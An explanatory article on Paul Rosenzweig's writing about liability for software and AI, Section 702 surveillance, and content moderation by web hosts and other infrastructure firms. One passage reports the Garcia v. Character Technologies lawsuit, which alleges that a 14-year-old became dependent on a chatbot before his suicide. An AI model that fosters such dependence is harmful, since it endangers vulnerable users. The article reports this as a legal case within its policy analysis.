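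Liability may also lead to regulation. Rosenzweig said that once courts had made car manufacturers liable, the industry "ran for a regulatory response" because it did not want to face lawsuits under 51 sets of rules. He expected a similar response after more disasters like Colonial Pipeline. For AI, he predicted that regulation would come "far too early in the developmental cycle" because too much harm was already happening in public. He blamed the companies, saying they were acting so irresponsibly that they would be "regulated out the wazoo" in Europe and regulated in the United States as well.

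Jaffer agreed that regulation would come too soon, but thought fear would cause it, not harm. Events have partly supported both views. A teenager's death led to the best-known American lawsuit against a chatbot company, while the worry in Washington has been about what new models might do. According to *If the administration panics at every AI advance*, a May 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, the Trump administration began to back away from its light-touch policy only a couple of months after outlining it. The article attributes this to the release of models such as Claude Mythos, which can scan thousands of lines of code quickly and cheaply. Some officials wanted the White House to regulate AI "like an FDA drug."

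It is harder to say whether regulation has come too early. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, so Rosenzweig was right to expect early rules there. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) offers a historical argument for Rosenzweig's worry. Dickinson argues that new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, have inspired wonder, then fear, then laws that protect established companies and replace old legal principles with brittle special rules. A negligence standard avoids such special rules because courts already have it, but it can still come too late for the first people an AI product injures.

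### Negligence and its rivals

Rosenzweig applied the "reasonable man" standard to AI without arguing that it was better than other kinds of liability. Legal scholars have since worked out the alternatives in much more detail, and most discuss the companies that develop models more than he did.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, also favors negligence but would have courts expand it in two ways. First, a victim could recover for economic or emotional injury if a model behaved much as a human wrongdoer would, which might help the food suppliers get around the economic loss rule. Second, courts would borrow product liability's malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer a defect from how a product failed, even if nobody can identify the faulty part. This would help a victim who cannot explain why a model acted as it did.

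Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, would treat AI systems as products. The victim would then have to show that the product was defective, and the argument would be more about its design and warnings than about the company's conduct.

Gabriel Weil of Touro University goes further. He argues that courts could apply the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, to some AI development. A company would then have to pay for the harm it caused, however careful it had been. Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* describes his view that liability law may be the best tool for governing AI, because it can adapt without new legislation. Rosenzweig makes the same point about software.

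In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Lyons (2025) opposes special rules for AI like those in Colorado and New York City. He thinks they will discourage people from using AI and favor well-funded companies over start-ups and nonprofits. This criticism largely doesn't apply to Rosenzweig's standard, which would apply to a careless AI company exactly as it applies to a careless hotel. Jaffer would still say that legal fees have the same effect.

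### Courts and Congress since 2023

Courts have begun to apply ordinary tort law to AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025) argues that being software does not exempt AI from liability until a legislature acts. Three months later, a federal judge in Florida reached a similar result in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

Megan Garcia had sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She said he had become dependent on one of its chatbots. The judge let most of the case go forward, including claims for negligence and product liability. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component, much as another company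 had supplied Buick's wheel. The defendant in *MacPherson* was Buick, which sold the finished car, so the claim against Google goes beyond the deployers Rosenzweig was talking about.

The app had displayed a message that everything its characters said was made up, which is close to the notice Rosenzweig and Jaffer had agreed on. The message did not get the case dismissed, but the ruling left open whether such a message could ever be enough, because the judge had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what reasonable care required.

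Garcia's case supports Rosenzweig's forecast that courts would act before Congress, but only for the easier kind of claim. Garcia's son had died, and the economic loss rule does not bar claims over a death. The ruling would not help a supplier that lost an order, because that loss is purely economic.

Congress has started to consider liability for AI too. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs or inadequate warnings. The bill puts most of the duty on developers, whereas Rosenzweig put it on deployers. That month, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal also introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a Department of Energy testing program before release. Hawley thus proposed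 both liability and regulation, while Rosenzweig presented liability as a better alternative to regulation.

### AI and the security of code

Rosenzweig continued to discuss AI as a regular guest on *The Cyberlaw Podcast*. Its host, Stewart Baker, is a former general counsel of the National Security Agency and former assistant secretary for policy at the Department of Homeland Security. Baker's written summaries paraphrase these conversations. Baker (2024) reports that in February 2024 the two speculated that training a model on many different tasks teaches it to generalize. Baker advised taking this "with a grain of salt" because they were lawyers.

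In an April 2024 episode of The Cyberlaw Podcast, Rosenzweig went through a federal review board's report on how China had used a compromised Microsoft signing key to get into US government email. The episode summary, reproduced in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Cyberlaw Podcast*, says that Microsoft had lost its focus on security and would struggle to recover it while it felt compelled to build AI into everything. This is the externality argument again, with a company spending its money on AI instead of security. The episode also covered Microsoft's warning that China was using AI on social media to probe American weaknesses, apparently without much effect.

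AI tools that look for flaws in code could change what his negligence rule requires, though these summaries do not attribute that point to him. In the earlier example, the software vendor's $200,000 repair was not worth making because the flaw caused average losses of $100,000 a year. If an AI system could find and fix the flaw for $20,000, a court might consider the same vendor negligent for not fixing it. Attackers can also use such tools, which makes a break-in more likely and the repair more valuable.

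The tools also bear on the question Rosenzweig avoided by changing the subject to AI. The April 2024 episode included a real case much like Jaffer's example of the Russian agents. A well-organized group had used persuasion and bullying to gain a trusted role on XZ, an open-source compression project, and had added a backdoor. The code was weeks from reaching every version of Linux when a Microsoft employee noticed it. It would have been unreasonable to expect four programmers to catch that in 2023, but if a cheap scan can reliably find such code, a court could expect them to run one.

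## Surveillance, online content and government power

Rosenzweig does not trust agencies to regulate software, but he has defended giving intelligence agencies broad access to communications as long as courts and Congress supervise them. He has also asked whether companies that provide basic internet services, such as web hosts and payment firms, should do more to limit harmful content.

Rosenzweig's main writings on surveillance concern Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008 to let the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. In *Maintaining America's Ability to Collect Foreign Intelligence*, Rosenzweig, Stimson and Shedd (2016) urged Congress to renew the section in full and remove its expiry date. A year later the conservative news site The Daily Signal ran a series arguing for renewal. Rosenzweig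 wrote the first article with David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the second alone. Jamil Jaffer, who later opposed him in the debate on software liability, wrote the fourth.

### How the program collects messages

The attorney general and the director of national intelligence jointly authorize the surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the procedures for choosing targets and handling the data, but not the individual targets. The government may not target Americans or anyone inside the United States. It also may not engage in "reverse targeting," which means targeting a foreigner as a pretext for reading the messages of someone in the United States.

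Collection starts with a selector, such as a suspected terrorist's email address. Under the PRISM program, the National Security Agency (NSA) sends the selector to a company like Google, which must hand over messages to and from that address. In "upstream" collection, the NSA gets messages from the companies that run the internet's main cables. Upstream collection used to include messages that only mentioned a selector, so it could pick up an email between two Americans. The NSA said in April 2017 that it would stop collecting such messages, though Rosenzweig still described the practice as part of the program that November.

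When the NSA monitors a suspect who writes to a cousin in Ohio, it also gets the cousin's side of the exchange. Lawyers call this incidental collection. In *Anti-Terror Law’s Safeguards Against Incidental Collection of Domestic Data Are Sufficient*, Rosenzweig (2017) considered it unavoidable and pointed out that it also happens with ordinary criminal wiretaps.

Shedd and Rosenzweig (2017), in *How the Section 702 Program Helps America Thwart Terrorist Plots*, wrote that more than 25 percent of "all current U.S. intelligence" depended on the program. The figure comes from a 2014 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan federal watchdog, but there it covers only the NSA's reports on international terrorism, over a quarter of which used Section 702 data. The 2016 paper quotes the board's report in a footnote. The board also found that the program had helped disrupt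 specific plots, though most of the details are classified. The Guardian disputed two of the three public examples, reporting that ordinary tip-offs had started those investigations.

### The safeguards he thought sufficient

Rosenzweig relied mainly on "minimization," a set of court-approved rules on how long agencies may keep Americans' information and who may see it. Under one of these rules, an intelligence report calls an American something like "U.S. Person #3" unless the name matters to the inquiry. According to the 2016 paper, in 2015 the NSA issued 4,290 reports containing Section 702 information about Americans, and it left the identities masked in 3,168 of them.

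His argument also relied on supervision by Congress, the court and the oversight board, and he called the American system the "gold standard." The board had found no intentional misuse and an error rate well below 1 percent. That part of his argument is weaker now because President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving it without a quorum.

Critics complained that nobody knew how many Americans' messages the program collected. Rosenzweig and his co-authors had agreed in 2016 that an estimate would be useful, but a year later he called the complaint "in some ways a misdirection." An analyst who reads about a "Mr. Smith" usually doesn't know whether Smith is American or Australian, and finds out only if the message seems relevant to intelligence. To make a full count, the government would have to identify every American in the data, which would create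 a new database about them.

A sample would avoid most of that problem. In *Ample Safeguards of Civil Liberties Warrant FISA Section 702's Reauthorization By Congress*, the third article in the series, Wainstein and Mooney (2017) wanted Congress to require statistics, or at least some sampling or approximation. Rosenzweig later argued that cybersecurity policy depends on good measurements.

Rosenzweig thought the important number was how often officials searched the data for Americans, which he put at fewer than 200 queries a year. This was a serious mistake that seems to come from the 198 search terms for Americans that the NSA approved in 2013. An analyst can use one term many times, and the number covered only one agency. His own 2016 paper cited 4,672 terms and 23,800 queries for 2015, excluding the FBI. The government later published an FBI figure of up to 3.4 million queries in the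 year ending November 2021. More than half came from one investigation into Russian attempts to hack critical infrastructure, and many queries can concern the same person, so the searches involved far fewer than 3.4 million Americans.

### Searching for Americans without a warrant

The main civil-liberties objection to the program concerns these searches. To tap an American's email, an FBI agent normally has to show a judge probable cause. Under Section 702, an agent could search for the same person's address and read any matching messages in the part of the collection that the NSA had shared with the FBI. The collection needs no warrant because its targets are foreigners abroad, whom the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches does not protect. That reason does not apply when an agent searches for an American. According to Lawfare, supporters of a warrant rule call these "backdoor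 searches."

The ACLU's *Trump, Hypocritically, Moves to Make Temporary Surveillance Powers Permanent* cites a 2011 court opinion that put the full collection at over 250 million internet communications, most of which the government kept for five years by default. The 2016 paper conceded that a search only had to be "reasonably likely" to return foreign intelligence, a test that was "especially easy" to meet and required no suspicion of the American.

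Rosenzweig answered that there is no back door, because a query collects nothing new. He compared it to police who enter a house to stop a domestic dispute and see drugs on the coffee table, which they don't have to ignore. But an agent who types in someone's name is looking for that person, while the officers found the drugs by chance. A better comparison would be a detective who checks a fingerprint against police files, which needs no warrant, although those files don't contain years of private correspondence.

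His other legal argument was that the Supreme Court allows some searches without a warrant for "special needs," such as testing high school athletes for drugs. He thought foreign intelligence was at least as special a need. But the exception covers needs "beyond the normal need for law enforcement," and looking for evidence of an ordinary fraud is normal law enforcement. In 2015 Judge Thomas Hogan of the surveillance court avoided this problem by weighing the program as a whole instead of each query. He upheld the FBI's rules, partly because searches for ordinary crimes rarely found anything in Section 702 data. Rosenzweig agreed with Hogan that the risk of misuse was "remote, if not entirely theoretical."

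An opinion from the same court, released in 2023, described an FBI search covering more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign influence to justify the search.

The case law has also changed since Rosenzweig wrote that every court to examine the program had upheld it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for extended records of a cell phone's location. Machtiger (2021) argues that the court's nonbinding remarks about modern technology could support closer scrutiny of incidental collection. He applies them to the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn man who had pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that the incidental collection was lawful but that searching the data for information about an American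 required a separate Fourth Amendment review. In an opinion released in January 2025, the trial court ruled that the FBI should have had a warrant for its searches in his case, but it did not suppress the evidence.

The strongest argument for Rosenzweig's position is practical. If the FBI learns that a foreign terrorist has been writing to someone in Denver, it may not yet have probable cause against that person, and the messages may be the only way to get it. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law makes a related objection to two 2026 bills that would have required a warrant or a court order, saying this would make intelligence collection "more difficult, if not impossible."

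This is a good reason not to demand a warrant for every search, but it does not justify warrantless searches for ordinary crimes. The House bill that Jaffer criticized in 2017 drew roughly that line. By his account in The Daily Signal, agents could still have used the data for foreign intelligence, but would have needed a warrant to read the results of a search in a criminal case. Rosenzweig does not oppose warrants in general. The Daily Signal lists an article in which he asks why the government should need a warrant to read mail but not email.

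### The "wall" before September 11

Rosenzweig thought the critics' proposals would bring back the "wall," the barriers that separated intelligence and criminal investigators before the attacks of September 11, 2001. He made this point briefly, citing the 9/11 Commission's view that the barriers had contributed to the failure to prevent the attacks.

Jaffer explained that courts had allowed this kind of surveillance only if its primary purpose was intelligence, so officials restricted what the two groups could tell each other. One group was investigating the bombing of the USS Cole, a Navy destroyer, while another was following leads on two of the future hijackers. The investigations were linked, but information moved slowly between them. An FBI agent warned in an email that "someday someone will die." Jaffer acknowledged that there was no specific evidence that better sharing would have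 stopped the attacks.

The comparison is only partly right. The wall kept investigators from sharing what they already knew. Under a warrant rule for searches, an NSA analyst who found a plot in a target's messages could still warn the FBI. The rule would resemble the wall if the crucial message were unread in the FBI's own files and the agent lacked the evidence to get a warrant. Jaffer's version of the argument is mainly about that case.

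### The law after his articles

Congress renewed Section 702 in January 2018 and again, for two years, in 2024. The 2024 law banned FBI searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, a practice Rosenzweig had defended. Restore the Fourth (2026), a civil-liberties group, quotes the Brennan Center, which called the ban a sham because it would have stopped the FBI from accessing Americans' messages in only two instances in 2022. Rosenzweig had argued that the searches did little harm because they were so rare, but if they were that rare, banning them also did little to hinder investigators.

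Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, the first lapse since 2008. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) attributes the breakdown in talks to President Trump's choice of a housing official, Bill Pulte, as acting director of national intelligence. EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) denies that this was the only reason. The surveillance continued because the court had approved it in March for another year, so companies must keep complying until March 2027 or risk large fines.

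When that approval runs out, the government will have no authority to run the program under Section 702, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. The program's predecessor began that way under President George W. Bush. A new executive order would revive the complaint of executive overreach, which Rosenzweig and his co-authors wrote in 2016 had largely been answered by congressional approval.

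Rosenzweig wrote his articles before the FBI figures, the Hasbajrami rulings and the lapse, so they don't show whether he would still want the program renewed unchanged.

### Moderating content beyond social media

Rosenzweig's work on online content uses the same idea as his case for software liability, the least-cost avoider. Rosenzweig (2022), in *Countering Harmful Content*, began with a friend's video promoting a book called *The Hidden Nazi*. YouTube took it down, probably because of the word "Nazi," and needed two weeks to restore it. Meanwhile, images of child sexual abuse were spreading faster than platforms could remove them. He concluded that the platforms were making too many mistakes in both directions, and asked whether other companies could do better. Borrowing from two colleagues at American University, he divided these companies into three layers:

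- **Logical services** make websites reachable and keep them running. They include internet providers, web hosts, cloud companies, the domain name system and firms that block attacks.
- **Content services** include social media platforms, search engines and app stores.
- **Financial services** such as PayPal move the money.

Companies outside social media already have this power. American University Washington College of Law's *Addressing Harmful Content Online* describes how the security company Cloudflare dropped 8chan, a message board that had carried the manifesto of a mass shooter in El Paso, Texas. The site temporarily went offline.

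Rosenzweig's 2022 essay was a list of research questions. He wanted to study when internet companies should restrict content, and worried that a few of them already made these decisions with little transparency. He suggested that the research might produce model terms of service and ways to hold the companies accountable, and left open whether government should intervene through laws, taxes or subsidies. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website, misdescribes the essay when it says that he "argued for increased censorship" and proposed restrictions at every level of the internet.

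Two years later, Rosenzweig (2024) took a firmer position in *Content Moderation and the Least Cost Avoider*, arguing that companies other than social media platforms should take on "significant responsibility" for reducing harmful content. He had no data to calculate the cheapest solution, so he compared companies by what they know about the harm, how well they can prevent it, how precisely they can act, whether they can change other people's behavior, and how much legitimate speech they would block by mistake.

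Rosenzweig considered web hosts an "attractive, but imperfect" choice for moderating content. They deal directly with their customers and can see what they publish, but would have to build a moderation system from nothing. There are many hosts, which protects customers who are wrongly banned but also lets rightly banned ones move elsewhere. Content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to users so that pages load faster, were a poor choice in his view because dropping a site from one only slows it down. He thought search engines were worth considering, but expected Google and Microsoft to resist.

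His list includes the harm to legitimate speech, but liability would give a host little reason to care about it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a host earns $200 a year from each customer and would owe $10,000 for a harmful one. It would save money by dropping any customer with more than a 2 percent chance of being harmful, even though most of the people it dropped would have done nothing wrong. Their lost speech is a negative externality too, borne by them and their readers. Hosts also remove content less precisely than platforms do, since a host may have to take down a whole website over one page.

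The essay did not call for a specific law. A company that voluntarily drops a customer does not violate the First Amendment, which restricts only the government. A law requiring companies to drop customers could violate it, because much false or hateful speech is lawful. Section 230 also protects web hosts, as well as social media platforms, from most suits over what their users publish. Three weeks after the essay appeared, the Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that government efforts to change which views platforms convey "interfere with protected speech," in a passage that the International Center for Law & Economics quotes. That passage concerned the main feeds of social media sites. A web host doesn't select or arrange posts in the same way, so it might have a weaker First Amendment claim, but its customers would still have their own claims.
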